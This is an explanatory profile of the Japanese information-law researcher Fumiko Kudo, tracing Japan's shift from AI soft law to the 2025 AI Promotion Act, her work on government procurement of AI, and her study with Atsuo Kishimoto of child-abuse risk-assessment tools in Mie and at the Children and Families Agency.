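# Fumiko Kudo on AI governance, law and ethics in Japan

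## Fumiko Kudo's career and the Japanese approach to AI rules

Fumiko Kudo (工藤郁子) is a Japanese researcher in information law and public policy who studies how governments and companies should govern data and artificial intelligence. She is a specially appointed associate professor at the University of Osaka's Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues, according to her slides for a Tohoku University seminar on 21 July 2026, *AI for Scienceの政策動向* ("Policy trends in AI for Science") (Kudo, 2026).

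Her views are influential in Japan mainly because of the committees she has sat on. The best known is the Cabinet Office AI panel (AI制度研究会), an expert group the government set up in August 2024. According to her profile on the OECD's AI policy site, *Fumiko Kudo*, the panel's recommendations laid the groundwork for the country's AI legislation. Her seat on the panel is evidence of access, but it doesn't prove that the panel adopted her opinions. Before joining the panel, she spent about three years at an organisation that brought ministers and companies together.

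### From the World Economic Forum to Osaka

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss body that runs the annual Davos meeting, opened its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan in July 2018 with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Asia-Pacific Initiative, a Tokyo think tank. Kudo joined in the summer of 2020 and held the title of Project Strategy Lead. She wrote the account of the data governance project in the Forum's *Five Years of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2023).

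Much of that project concerned Data Free Flow with Trust, a policy that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed at Davos in January 2019. Its aim is to let data cross borders easily, so that the digital economy can grow, while governments keep protecting fundamental rights. This is hard in practice because each country has its own data laws, and a company moving data between several countries has to find out what each one requires. METI appointed Kudo to its expert group on the policy in November 2021. In December 2022 the centre sent METI a proposal, developed with the University of St. Gallen, for a registry of the rules on cross-border transfers that software could query directly. The following month METI released the expert group's report, which contained a plan for a new international framework, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, to put the policy into effect.

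Japan held the G7 presidency that year. On 28 April 2023 the centre hosted the Digital Transformation Summit in Ikaho, Gunma prefecture, as an official public-private event of the G7 digital ministers' meeting. Eight public figures, three of them Japanese ministers, met more than 100 people from the private sector. One of the seven sessions was about AI. In it, five months after ChatGPT's release, the internal affairs minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, the Turin professor Ugo Pagallo and managers from Meta, Microsoft, Google and NEC discussed how to design and use generative AI in a more human-centred way. The G7 digital ministers mentioned the summit in their declaration and endorsed the new data framework. In May Kudo reported the summit's results to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, and the G7 leaders endorsed the framework at Hiroshima.

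According to her OECD profile, Kudo organised the summit. She shared the credit, thanking colleagues, fellows, interns and outside collaborators, and called the outcome "a historic achievement". The source is an anniversary publication by the hosts, so its judgements of the centre's influence deserve some caution. The timing is stronger evidence of influence, since a proposal from a committee on which Kudo sat in January had become an agreed G7 text by the end of April.

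The exact date of her move to Osaka is less clear. She was still Project Strategy Lead in June 2023, and by 24 January 2024 the Osaka University ELSI Center's *Updates* listed a report under her name on the gender pay gap at the online marketplace Mercari. The centre now lists her in its practice research division under Atsuo Kishimoto, a specialist in risk research, alongside sociologists, philosophers and a fellow from NEC who works on face recognition. Another division includes an assistant professor affiliated with Mercari. The centre thus works closely with some of the companies its researchers write about, which gives them access to material but also means they are not outside auditors.

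In 2025 Kudo shared an Excellence Award in the Rakuten Technology Excellence Awards with Toshiya Jitsuzumi and Arisa Ema, according to Ema's page, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*. Ema, a University of Tokyo scholar of science and technology, sat on the council that produced Japan's 2019 AI principles and on the government's AI Strategy Council.

### Advisory work in Tokyo and Brussels

Besides the Cabinet Office panel, Kudo lists two current government roles that extend her advisory work beyond AI regulation itself. She belongs to the patent system subcommittee of METI's Industrial Structure Council, which took up a list of open questions about patent law in April 2025. She is also an expert member of an education ministry working group on how to manage, use and circulate the research data needed for AI-based science.

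In her fourth role, Kudo was a member of working group 4 on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The group worked on the governance part of the code for the most powerful models, which covers who inside a company is responsible for serious risks and how the company documents those risks and reports serious incidents. Independent chairs wrote the drafts and members commented on them, so her membership does not show that any particular clause came from her. It gave her a close view of a system in which a voluntary code is tied to a binding statute, an arrangement Japan did not have at the time.

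### Three books

Kudo has co-authored at least three books on AI and law, all in Japanese. Two came out in 2018, when Japanese publishers were releasing many books on the subject.

Kudo contributed the chapter on elections to *AI and the Constitution* (『AIと憲法』), edited by the constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto. Akemi Yokota reviewed the book in *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学* (Yokota, 2019), whose title means roughly "public law for keeping efficiency and economic rationality within moderate bounds". Yokota described it as a specialist work presented as a popular one, and thought it unusual because it tried to change what ordinary readers take a constitution to be. In Japan, the word "constitution" brings to mind the dispute over Article 9, the clause renouncing war. People who look beyond that dispute tend to think of a constitution as a set of limits on the state. In his introduction,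 Yamamoto adds that the state must also act to ensure that constitutional principles hold in the marketplace.

The difference matters for AI when, for example, a private company scores job applicants with software that treats some of them unfairly. A constitution that only restrains the state hardly applies to this case, but if it also obliges the state to protect people in markets, a government that leaves the company alone may be failing in its duty. Yokota reports that the book looks for uses of AI that are in harmony with constitutional principles, and allows that good implementation could help to realise them. Yamamoto did not conclude that the law should hold AI back. This is the editor's framing of a collective volume, and Kudo and the other contributors may not agree with all of it.

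The second book, *Robots, AI and the Law* (『ロボット・AIと法』), is organised as a legal textbook and edited by Masao Yanaga of the University of Tsukuba and George Shishido of the University of Tokyo. The contents list in 弥永 and 宍戸 (Yanaga and Shishido, 2018), *ロボット・AIと法*, shows that Kudo wrote the second chapter, on international trends in law and policy for robots and AI. It comes between Shishido's opening survey and the more philosophical essays, including one by Yamamoto on whether robots and AI rob people of their dignity. The preface, Yuhikaku's *はしがき*, justifies the book on the grounds that society will not accept and use robots without some new law, and that old law, written by people who did not foresee such machines, could have bad results if left unchanged. An English notice of the same book, Yanaga and Shishido's *Robot / AI to Ho* (2018), links Japanese interest in the technology to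 the falling birthrate and ageing population, which give the country growing reasons to rely on machines.

Dignity, the subject of Yamamoto's essay, returns in the title of the third book, *Dignity and AI/Robots* (『尊厳とAI・ロボット』).

### ELSI, soft law and Japan's AI guidelines

The name of Kudo's research centre includes ELSI, a term that recurs throughout her work. It stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises, and also refers to research on them. Manami Sasaoka, who heads a similar research group at Yokohama National University, explains the method in *新規科学技術のELSI／RRIに関わる総合的研究とハブ機能の構築* (笹岡, 2025). Too much is unknown about a new technology for anyone to judge its risks well at the start. The usual response is to tighten the rules after a major accident, pollution or a grave violation of human rights. ELSI researchers try to predict the effects on society, the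 economy, culture and people's ideas of right and wrong while the technology is still taking shape.

Sasaoka came to the subject in 2021, when she joined a group of meteorologists who wanted to weaken typhoons. The experience convinced her that legal and social researchers working inside technical projects still lacked an established method and needed to pool many worked examples, including failures. Kudo's case studies of procurement and child protection are such examples.

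ELSI research can identify a problem without settling whether hard law or soft law should deal with it. Hard law consists of binding rules, such as statutes, that authorities or courts can enforce. Soft law consists of guidelines, standards and codes that guide conduct but carry no legal penalties of their own. A company that ignores a guideline pays no fine, but it may lose customers or contracts, and a court may later use the guideline to judge whether the company took reasonable care.

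Japan began with soft law for AI and kept to it for years. At a G7 meeting in 2016 the Japanese government proposed common principles for AI developers, and on 28 July 2017 a council under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published draft AI research and development guidelines. The title describes them as "for international discussions", and they were addressed as much to other governments as to Japanese engineers. The ministry's *AIガイドライン比較表*, a table comparing AI guidelines, shows that many already existed. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had issued its own ethical guidelines in February 2017, the same month as the Asilomar principles of the American Future of Life Institute.

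A central government council then issued the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI on 29 March 2019. They are based on human dignity, diversity and sustainability, and cover how society as a whole, not only developers, should prepare for AI, including through education and fair competition. The European Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI ten days later, and the OECD adopted its recommendation on 22 May. In August the ministry's council added guidelines for organisations that use AI, to go with the earlier draft for those that build it.

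Generative AI prompted Japan's next steps. As G7 host in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced eleven guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI systems, as Kyoko Yoshinaga recounts in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025). In April 2024, METI and the internal affairs ministry merged their separate guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, which cover companies that develop AI, provide it in products and services, or use it in their work. The guidelines are still in force, and the ministries keep revising them. As of August 2026, the latest version was 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a newsletter on business and human rights.

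When the Cabinet Office convened Kudo's panel in August 2024, Japan had been issuing AI principles and guidelines for seven years but had no general AI statute. *Agile Governance and Artificial Intelligence*, by Davide Luigi Totaro of Hitotsubashi University, describes the earlier period as one of self-regulation, ethical principles and dialogue among interested parties, followed by a more structured mixture of hard and soft law. Yoshinaga considers this mixture effective in Japan's legal and cultural setting. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 has not made the distinction between hard and soft law clearer. The law firm One Asia Lawyers classes the Act as hard law, although it contains no penalties, and warns clients not to conclude that they can ignore the guidelines around it.

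Kudo's part in the ethics principles themselves appears small. Her 2018 chapter on international trends came out between the draft guidelines and the Social Principles, when governments were still working out what such documents should contain. In March 2023 the Osaka University ELSI Center announced that it had collaborated on the Japanese translation of the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of principles for responsible AI. The announcement lists no individuals, and Kudo was still working for the World Economic Forum's centre at the time. Her only link to the translation is that it involved her later employer.

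### Who argued for agile governance

Much Japanese writing on soft law uses the phrase "agile governance", which means setting goals and then repeatedly revising the rules as technology and evidence change, with companies and citizens taking part. For example, a ministry writing a conventional rule for delivery robots might prescribe their brakes, weight and top speed. Under agile governance, it would set a safety goal and let the operator decide how to reach it. The operator would report what happened on the streets, and both would revise their rules in response.

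The idea came from frustration inside METI. Chizuru Suga, the official who became the first head of the Japan centre, recalled in the World Economic Forum's anniversary volume that she first noticed the problem in financial technology, where regulators would update a law one year and find it obsolete the next. She and a group of lawyers found the same problem in transport and healthcare. They blamed Japan's habit of regulating each industry under its own statute, and proposed flexible rules that would apply across industries. The proposal won praise but changed little until the new centre took it up. The centre's agile governance project pressed for a review of rules written for paper-based procedures, and the Digital Agency, founded in 2021, later reviewed tens of thousands of laws and regulations.

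Hiroki Habuka, a research professor of law at Kyoto University who also runs a consultancy called Smart Governance, is the academic most closely associated with the term "agile governance". The World Economic Forum's short profile *Hiroki Habuka* defines it as a distributed model with many participants that combines regulation, corporate governance and the management of risks in technical systems. Habuka and his Kyoto colleague Tatsuhiko Inatani attended the 21 February 2023 meeting of METI's study group on new governance models. The minutes, *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第19回 議事録* (2023), do not list Kudo among the members present. Kyoto's law and policy centre, KILAP, has since applied agile governance to linked computer systems. In its *令和6年度共同研究調査報告書* (2025), whoever designs or runs one part of such a network updates its rules flexibly, in dialogue with the people affected.

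METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025) ties the effectiveness of agile governance to a joint reform of regulation, sanctions and liability, although the term is sometimes taken as a euphemism for having no hard law. Existing law tends to assume that somebody can fix the right answer in advance, which nobody can do when technology changes fast. Companies therefore have little incentive to experiment in good faith unless they know how the law will treat them when something goes wrong.

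Kudo worked in the same office as the agile governance project, but on a different project. In April 2023 the centre held an Agile Governance Summit in Shibuya the day before her own summit in Ikaho, with separate sessions and speakers. In the World Economic Forum volume, she came closest to the doctrine when she wrote that effective data governance requires processes with many kinds of participants, in which regulators cooperate and engineers collaborate. She included the participation found in agile governance but not its central feature, the repeated revision of rules. Suga, Habuka, Inatani and METI made the case for agile governance, and Kudo's presence among them is not evidence that she advocated it.

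## Government purchasing of AI as a way to set rules

The Cabinet Office AI panel first met on 2 August 2024 at the prime minister's office, in a joint session with its parent body, the AI Strategy Council. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the panel. Kudo was one of the 13 other members, who included academics, lawyers, a consumer adviser and staff of Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Sanae Takaichi, then the science and technology minister, asked the panel to consider whether Japan needed a law as well as guidelines. Her remarks are in the minutes, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

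Prime Minister Fumio Kishida closed the meeting with four principles. The government should handle risks while promoting innovation, starting from guidelines and adding measures in proportion to the risk. The system should be flexible enough to keep up with technology and business. It should work alongside other countries' systems and follow international guidelines. Finally, the government itself should buy and use AI properly, because its conduct has a large effect on everyone else.

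After the ministers left, one member took up this last point. The member said that public procurement is midway between hard law and soft law, and is easy to tackle because it concerns the government's own behaviour. There was already a lively debate about public purchases of face recognition, but much less about generative AI. The minutes do not name the speaker, so the remark cannot be credited to Kudo. She gave her own views on the subject in slides submitted under her name that December.

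### Kudo's argument

Kudo's slides, *「政府によるAIの適正な調達と利用」に関する政策動向* ("Policy trends in the proper procurement and use of AI by government"), are dated 26 December 2024. Earlier, while at the World Economic Forum's Japan centre, she gave a METI study group a presentation called *AI原則と公共調達* ("AI principles and public procurement").

Kudo notes that public procurement accounts for roughly 10–15% of GDP in OECD countries, counting local governments and public-interest corporations as well as central government, and that spending on IT systems is rising. Many governments already use procurement to pursue other policies, such as protecting the environment, promoting gender equality or helping small firms. She calls this "strategic procurement" and observes that several countries are now trying it with AI to encourage both innovation and responsible use.

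A government's request for proposals sets out what an AI system must do, and an evaluation scheme such as ISMAP, the Japanese government's security assessment for cloud services, sets the standard bidders must meet. Kudo reports an expectation that such documents will also work as benchmarks and soft law. Suppose a ministry will only buy chatbots that log their answers. A supplier that wants the contract has to add logging, and may find it cheaper to sell the same version to everyone than to maintain two. A private company with no AI experts of its own can copy the ministry's specification.

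Kudo gives no figures on how far ISMAP has changed what private companies buy, so this part of the argument describes a plausible mechanism whose effect has not been measured. It has some support from the supply side, where companies answering a survey by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, asked for AI procurement standards that they could consult as they do ISMAP. The mechanism is also limited because companies that don't want to sell to the government can ignore its tenders.

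### Risks before and after generative AI

Kudo divides the risks of public-sector AI into two periods. Before generative AI, the worry was software that analyses data about individuals. Her examples are real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces, immigration screening, the selection of children for nursery places, and services that an authority offers to people before they apply. Such systems can invade privacy, lead to mass surveillance or discriminate. When officials cannot explain how the software reached a result, it is also hard to hold anyone responsible for the decision.

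With generative AI, attention moved to false information and security. A government might use a chatbot to answer residents' questions, machine translation to reach people who don't read Japanese, or a model to write code for its own software. The chatbot could give wrong advice about medicine or public health. Someone could also make it reveal confidential information by hiding instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection). An unnamed member had made much the same distinction between the two periods at the August meeting.

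Kudo adds three risks that have more to do with purchasing than with the technology. A government may adopt AI too late, as Japan did with digital services in the pandemic, which she calls by the common phrase "digital defeat". It may depend too heavily on foreign services, which a conflict could cut off. And officials may form corrupt ties with particular companies.

These risks are difficult to reduce all at once. A ministry worried about being late will probably buy a ready product from a large foreign provider, while one that wants to avoid foreign dependence may favour a few domestic firms. The panel had already heard a version of this problem on 10 September 2024, when Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, urged the government to promote domestic language models (AI制度研究会, 2024). A member asked how the government could do so without holding back innovation, and the company suggested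 confining the preference to settings such as public purchasing rules. In her slides, Kudo treats dependence as a risk but does not propose a preference for Japanese products.

### The Canadian, British and American models

Most of the slides describe what other governments had done by December 2024. Canada's procedure came out of a controversy in 2018, when the government was testing an AI system to speed up immigration applications and researchers at the University of Toronto published a report warning of discrimination and breaches of privacy. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. A department that wants software to assist or replace an official's judgement must first complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. The higher the level, the more the department must do to reduce the risk.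 The government publishes the results online.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, from November 2021, deals with disclosure. A government department fills in a template with two tiers. The first, for the general public, gives the system's name, how and why the department uses it, and where to find out more. The second, for specialists, covers who is responsible, how the algorithm works, what data it uses, how it affects decisions, and what the department has done about the risks. Kudo described using the standard as voluntary and said the completed records were published on a government website.

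Nursery admissions illustrate the difference between the Canadian and British procedures, although Kudo only lists them as an example and does not work through the case. A Japanese city might want software to rank applications by facts such as the parents' working hours and the number of siblings. Under the Canadian procedure, staff would answer the questionnaire before using the system. If it scored high, they would have to take stronger precautions, and residents could read the assessment. Under the British procedure, a parent could learn from the first tier that the city used such software and why, and a researcher could check in the second tier whether an official reviewed the ranking or simply accepted it. But a general record of how the software works would not explain why the city turned down a particular child.

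California's guidelines of March 2024 distinguish intentional purchases, where an agency sets out to buy a generative AI product, from incidental ones, where generative AI is part of something else the agency buys. A purchasing department can easily miss the incidental kind. If the city in the example hired a contractor to process nursery applications, and the contractor used a chatbot to summarise them, the city would have bought generative AI without asking for it. California also requires agencies to name the staff who will monitor a generative AI product after purchase, and those staff must take training.

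The US federal government went further for a time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 promised responsible government use of AI. In guidance issued under the order in March 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to put specific safeguards in place by 1 December 2024, for example against algorithmic discrimination, wherever AI could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies also had to publish a yearly list of such uses. Kudo warned that the change of administration made the order's future uncertain. Governments can withdraw purchasing rules quickly, particularly when the rules rest on an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. By 4 February the panel's secretariat had revised its draft recommendations to take account of a new presidential order.

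### What Kudo asked for, and what other members wanted

Kudo concluded that Japan had acted fairly early on security compared with other countries. In May 2023, its ministries agreed on rules for using ChatGPT and similar tools at work. She thought Japan now needed rules for responsible use that start from specific uses, and rules for responding to incidents.

Her third proposal, posed as a question, was an overall design for procurement that promotes innovation in AI and other fields. Japan's Accounts Act sets the rules for government purchasing, but Kudo found only guidelines, and no provision in the Act, for encouraging innovation broadly. European countries, the United States and South Korea had schemes covering the stages of a product's development. A public body can pay for research up to a prototype when nothing on the market meets its need, place the first large order for a product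 that is nearly ready, or combine the two in one partnership. Kudo wanted any such design to include reporting, auditing and controls, which are also relevant to the corruption she had warned about.

Another member, Miho Naganuma of NEC, who led a Keidanren working group, submitted a paper for the same session summarising the federation's survey of companies. The survey ran from 30 August to 11 September, and its results did not necessarily represent Keidanren's official position. The companies wanted existing law and soft law to remain central, with hard law only for risks that current statutes fail to cover. They also wanted government purchasing to sustain Japanese AI research and to give a wide range of suppliers fair opportunities, two aims that may conflict.

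Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University, was much less satisfied with soft law and argued in his memorandum that ethics alone is not enough. His main concern was software that judges job applicants' personality, ability or emotions. He cited research that finds little scientific basis for reading emotions from faces, and he doubted that Japanese employers gave applicants the explanation and right to object that the OECD's AI principles call for. He wanted ministries to enforce existing law first and consider new law where it fell short. Procurement rules would do little about this problem, because most buyers of such software are private employers.

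Hirano's paper adds a point about government purchasing that is missing from Kudo's. He argued that an authority that uses AI to make a decision against someone owes that person an explanation and a hearing, which it cannot give if the vendor keeps the system's workings secret. He cited a 2017 case in which teachers in Houston challenged dismissals based on an algorithm's scores. The court found that failing to explain the scores violated due process. It had also let the teachers' lawyers and expert see the vendor's source code under a duty of confidentiality. Hirano suggested writing disclosure duties into government contracts, which would help the parent in the nursery example.

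Yuko Harayama, an emeritus professor at Tohoku University, examined the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which she called the first legally binding treaty on the subject. It covers public bodies and the private companies that supply them. Governments that join must assess the risks to human rights and democracy, provide remedies for people whose rights AI has violated, and consider halting or banning uses incompatible with those values. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. Japan had taken part in the negotiations but was not among the first signatories. Harayama observed that other non-European governments had negotiated with their own future rules in mind, including risk assessments for government purchases. Such a treaty could make some of what Kudo described as good practice abroad an international obligation.

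### Was soft law enough?

The case against relying on guidelines had come up from the start. At the August meeting, a member who had explained the AI business guidelines to foreign companies said they lost interest when they heard there were no penalties. The same member worried that conscientious firms were making an effort for nothing, and suggested certification or subsidies for those that complied. Government contracts could serve as a similar reward.

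Companies mostly defended the existing approach. In the hearing of 12 September, recorded by AI制度研究会 (2024), the telecoms group NTT proposed starting with soft law, collecting cases of actual harm, and legislating where those cases showed a need. It thought excessive preventive rules could hold back innovation. Microsoft went further, proposing that developers of very high-risk models should have to notify the government and that operators of the computing infrastructure should need a licence. One panel member said that soft law alone lacked force and that ministries should monitor compliance, then revise guidelines or laws as necessary. A weakness of NTT's plan is that somebody must be harmed before the law changes, and an unnamed panel member called collecting cases the hardest part.

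The minutes keep the members anonymous, so they do not show what position, if any, Kudo took in this debate. In her slides, she calls for rules on the government's own use of AI but does not address whether the law should bind the developers of generative AI.

The slides also do not appear to have put procurement on the agenda. Kudo submitted them to a session that ran from 8:30 to 9:30 a.m. on 26 December, according to AI制度研究会 (2024). Half an hour after it ended, the panel met Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba to approve draft recommendations that already included the subject. Matsuo's summary listed proper government purchasing first among the measures against risk, according to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, promised purchasing guidelines by the spring, and his ministry had been preparing material on the subject since at least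 August. Kudo's slides surveyed foreign practice and listed gaps on a point that ministers had already accepted.

Ishiba ordered both a bill and the purchasing guidelines. Matsuo said the plan went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law. Companies would follow guidelines, but the government would gain some power to investigate and to ask them for information. Jiji Press (2024) reported that the draft reserved legal regulation for matters on which the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily.

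### From the recommendations to the AI Promotion Act

The public sent 4,557 comments on the draft in four weeks. About 2,000 individuals wrote most of them, many about false information and regulation. Another 340 came from 38 organisations, which often asked the government not to overdo investigations or certification. The panel approved the final text on 4 February 2025. According to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the secretariat had added examples and references to further laws but had not changed the substance. One member said at the meeting that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights can outweigh short-term innovation.

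Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. According to a Cabinet Office outline of November 2025, the Act creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every minister, and requires a basic plan for AI. The government must issue guidelines in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures. The Act has no penalties, so if a company refuses, the government must rely largely on persuasion, publicity and any other laws that apply.

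The day before the Act passed, the Upper House Cabinet Committee attached a non-binding resolution asking the government to study effective measures against companies that ignore its guidance and against those based abroad. The committee also asked the government to consider regulation graded by risk if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. But it asked the government not to place heavy disclosure burdens on companies, so the resolution does not point clearly towards stricter law. Two other requests are close to Kudo's work. The committee asked that public bodies protect people's rights when they use AI, and that the government's expert advisers include people who understand AI's ethical, legal and social issues.

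### The government's rules for buying generative AI

The government issued the purchasing rules on 27 May 2025, the same day as the resolution, in *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), which covers how ministries should buy and use generative AI. Although it is called a guideline, the government classes it as "normative", meaning ministries must follow it when they build and manage information systems. This makes it close to a binding rule for ministries, but it applies to suppliers only through the contracts they sign.

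Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, who keeps track of the ministry's generative AI and oversees its risks. Staff planning a purchase consult one checklist when they write the specification and another when they draft the contract. Ministries must keep checking safety and quality once the system is running. They can ask an expert advisory board for help with uses that may carry higher risk. The board's secretariat presented this as a way to let ambitious projects go ahead safely.

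In January 2026 the secretariat proposed changes because the technology and its uses were developing quickly and new risks could appear. The revised guideline of 12 June 2026 covers a wider range of generative AI than the first version, which covered only text-generating systems. It also takes account of the basic plan and national guidelines that the AI Promotion Act calls for, linking the purchasing rules to the statute.

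Of Kudo's three requests, the guideline best meets the one on incidents, as it has a section on responding to problems specific to generative AI. Ministries are also asked to judge the risk of each use separately, which partly meets her call for rules based on specific uses. The guideline does not cover her overall design for innovation procurement.

Many of the systems in Kudo's "before" category also fall outside the guideline, which covers ministries' use of generative AI. In Japan, municipalities allocate nursery places, and the software that ranks applicants need not be generative. The same is true of tools that score the risk of child abuse. The rules that followed the panel's work therefore deal mainly with the newer risks on Kudo's list, and leave the older problem of software that judges individuals to other laws and to the authorities that buy it.

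## AI in child protection: two cases

Two Japanese authorities have developed software to help judge whether a child is safe at home, a kind of software that the purchasing guideline does not cover. Child guidance centres (児童相談所), the public offices that receive reports of child abuse, make this judgement. They can take a child under 18 into temporary protection, which removes the child from the family for up to two months in principle. The centres are chronically short of staff. In fiscal 2022 they dealt with 214,843 abuse consultations, a record at the time, and took children into temporary protection because of abuse 29,860 times.

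Kudo and Atsuo Kishimoto, the head of her research centre, examined both tools in *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025), "A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment". It is number 60 in ELSI NOTE, the Osaka centre's series of short reports. News stories had left the impression that AI had failed in both places. Kishimoto and Kudo compared these stories with the official records.

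### The national tool

The Children and Families Agency wanted a tool to support the staff who make the final decision. Staff would enter 91 items about a case, such as whether and where the child was injured and how the parents behaved. The software would return scores from 0 to 100, including one for temporary protection and one for the risk of repeated abuse. The developers trained the software on about 5,000 abuse records and had almost finished a prototype by March 2024.

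Centres in ten local authorities then tested it on 100 real past cases. Their senior staff found 62 of the results doubtful. They thought the protection score was too high in 13 cases and too low in 41, and in another eight the range was too wide to be useful. The doubtful results included serious cases with very low scores. Part of the problem was the form, where staff could mark only whether an item applied, so a slight injury and a severe one could be recorded the same way. The form also left out weight loss, an important sign of neglect, but adding questions would have made an already long form longer.

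In December 2024 the agency postponed the release. It said that centres were unlikely to use the tool, and that the software was not accurate enough on its own and might lead staff to make wrong decisions. The public learned of this in March 2025, when the Yomiuri newspaper reported that the agency had shelved an abuse-detection AI costing a billion yen (roughly $7 million) after "errors" in 60% of cases.

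The 60% figure counts disagreements with experienced staff, and no one established independently which children had been in danger. Still, scores that were too low outnumbered scores that were too high by three to one, and low scores are the more worrying error for a tool of this kind. The problem was also foreseeable. The health ministry's *児童虐待におけるAIの活用等について*, slides on the use of AI against child abuse for a meeting in January 2022, listed among the difficulties the quality of past data and a gap between the AI's judgement and the instincts of veteran staff.

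Kishimoto and Kudo add details missing from the headlines. The billion yen appears to cover several years of specification, design, prototyping and testing. Design work began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when software was much worse at handling ordinary written language. The agency is still pursuing AI. It now plans to train a tool on written case notes, and has budgeted for software that transcribes and summarises interviews and telephone calls, which would relieve staff of paperwork without scoring anyone.

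### The 39% score in Mie

Mie Prefecture's tool is a separate system with a longer history. Two infants died there in fiscal 2012, one left in a hot car and the other beaten. The prefecture's child guidance centre settled its priorities before designing any risk assessment, and set them out in slides on introducing its AI system. The child's safety came before good relations with the parents, and staff were to drop the idea that the centre must never be wrong. The centre would accept protection that later proved unnecessary, but not a death that happened because staff had felt too unsure to act.

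Researchers at a national institute, AIST, analysed about 6,000 of the prefecture's cases from 2013 to 2018 and built a tablet application called AiCAN. It estimates the severity of abuse, the chance that it will recur and the need for protection. Staff can also use it to send photographs and notes from a visit. In July 2020 Mie became the first prefecture to put such a system into regular use. It said that in the best cases the time from a report to the end of the initial response had fallen from about 26 hours to about 10.

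In February 2022 a nursery school reported suspected abuse of a young girl. Her bruises were slight, the centre could not tell whether abuse had caused them, and her mother seemed willing to accept guidance. Staff decided to leave the girl at home and check on her regularly. The next day, the AI gave her case a "protection rate" of 39%. The girl died in May 2023, aged four, and police arrested her mother the following month on suspicion of injury resulting in death. Many reports gave the impression that the centre had left the girl at home because of the AI's score.

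The score cannot have caused the decision of February 2022, because staff had already made it. The score was also easy to misread. It meant that the centres had taken children into protection in 39% of past cases with a similar pattern of answers, not that this girl had a 39% chance of being in danger. The score then stayed the same for more than a year because staff could not meet the mother and daughter.

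Mie's review committee reached a similar conclusion in *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (2024). It found that staff had barely used the AI's analysis when they decided against protection, and login records did not show that the caseworker or a superior had looked at it that day. The committee mentioned AI in only two places and recommended better systems and training so that staff would use it more. Mie responded by requiring staff to check the AI's risk assessment.

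### Why Kishimoto and Kudo call AI a scapegoat

Kishimoto and Kudo argue that, in the coverage of the Mie case, people made the AI a "scapegoat" and paid less attention to the humans who had made the decision. They suggest that a child's death combined with a new technology encouraged a moral panic, in which the public condemns a technology out of proportion to what it has done. Arguing about whether to trust AI also draws attention away from other questions, such as why more than a year passed without a meeting.

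The argument is convincing about the first decision but weaker about what followed. A score of 39% remained on file for over a year, and the records that Kishimoto and Kudo cite do not establish whether anyone later found it reassuring. They also come close to identifying a weakness in the score itself. They point out that Mie's two centres had only 35 places for children in temporary protection, and that centres often cannot protect a child because they are full. A protection rate calculated from past decisions may therefore reflect a shortage of places as well as the danger to children.

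In *児童虐待防止のための AI 利用の倫理的問題について*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of using AI to prevent child abuse, outside researchers Kotani, Yonemura and colleagues analysed the risk that staff in Mie and in Tokyo's Edogawa ward would come to depend on the AI. In the Mie case, staff instead barely consulted it. The worry may still be valid, particularly now that Mie requires them to check the score.

Kishimoto and Kudo draw two lessons, the first about priorities. In a survey from December 2020, more than 90% of the centres that replied were not analysing their own working data. Nearly all used a paper risk assessment, but only about one in ten of those took steps to make staff score it consistently. Inconsistent records are poor training material for any model. The decision to speed up the development of AI tools had already been made in March 2019, and Kishimoto and Kudo ask whether ministers, who made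 it, should have dealt with the data first.

Their second lesson is that a public body should decide how it would stop a project before starting it. They call this the "ELSI of withdrawal". Japanese officials work under the assumption that the administration does not make mistakes, and cancelling a project can damage a career, so weak projects tend to continue. Kishimoto and Kudo want public bodies to set criteria in advance for going ahead or stopping, and to have a procedure for recording why a project failed. This is more specific than Kudo's earlier call for rules on incidents in government AI, and it applies even when no incident has occurred. The agency's tool is partly a success by this standard, because it was stopped after a trial on old cases, before it could affect a child.

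### From a chatbot to the news in one evening

In the second case, police arrested a well-known man at his home on the evening of 25 May 2026 on suspicion of assaulting his 18-year-old daughter. According to press reports, she had asked ChatGPT for advice, and it had directed her to a child guidance centre, which she phoned. The centre contacted the police at about 7 p.m. By 10:30 p.m. the news had reported both his arrest and his release. He announced his resignation the next morning, and people on social media attacked both him and his daughter. In a letter made public that day, she reportedly wrote that nobody was more surprised than she was when the police arrived.

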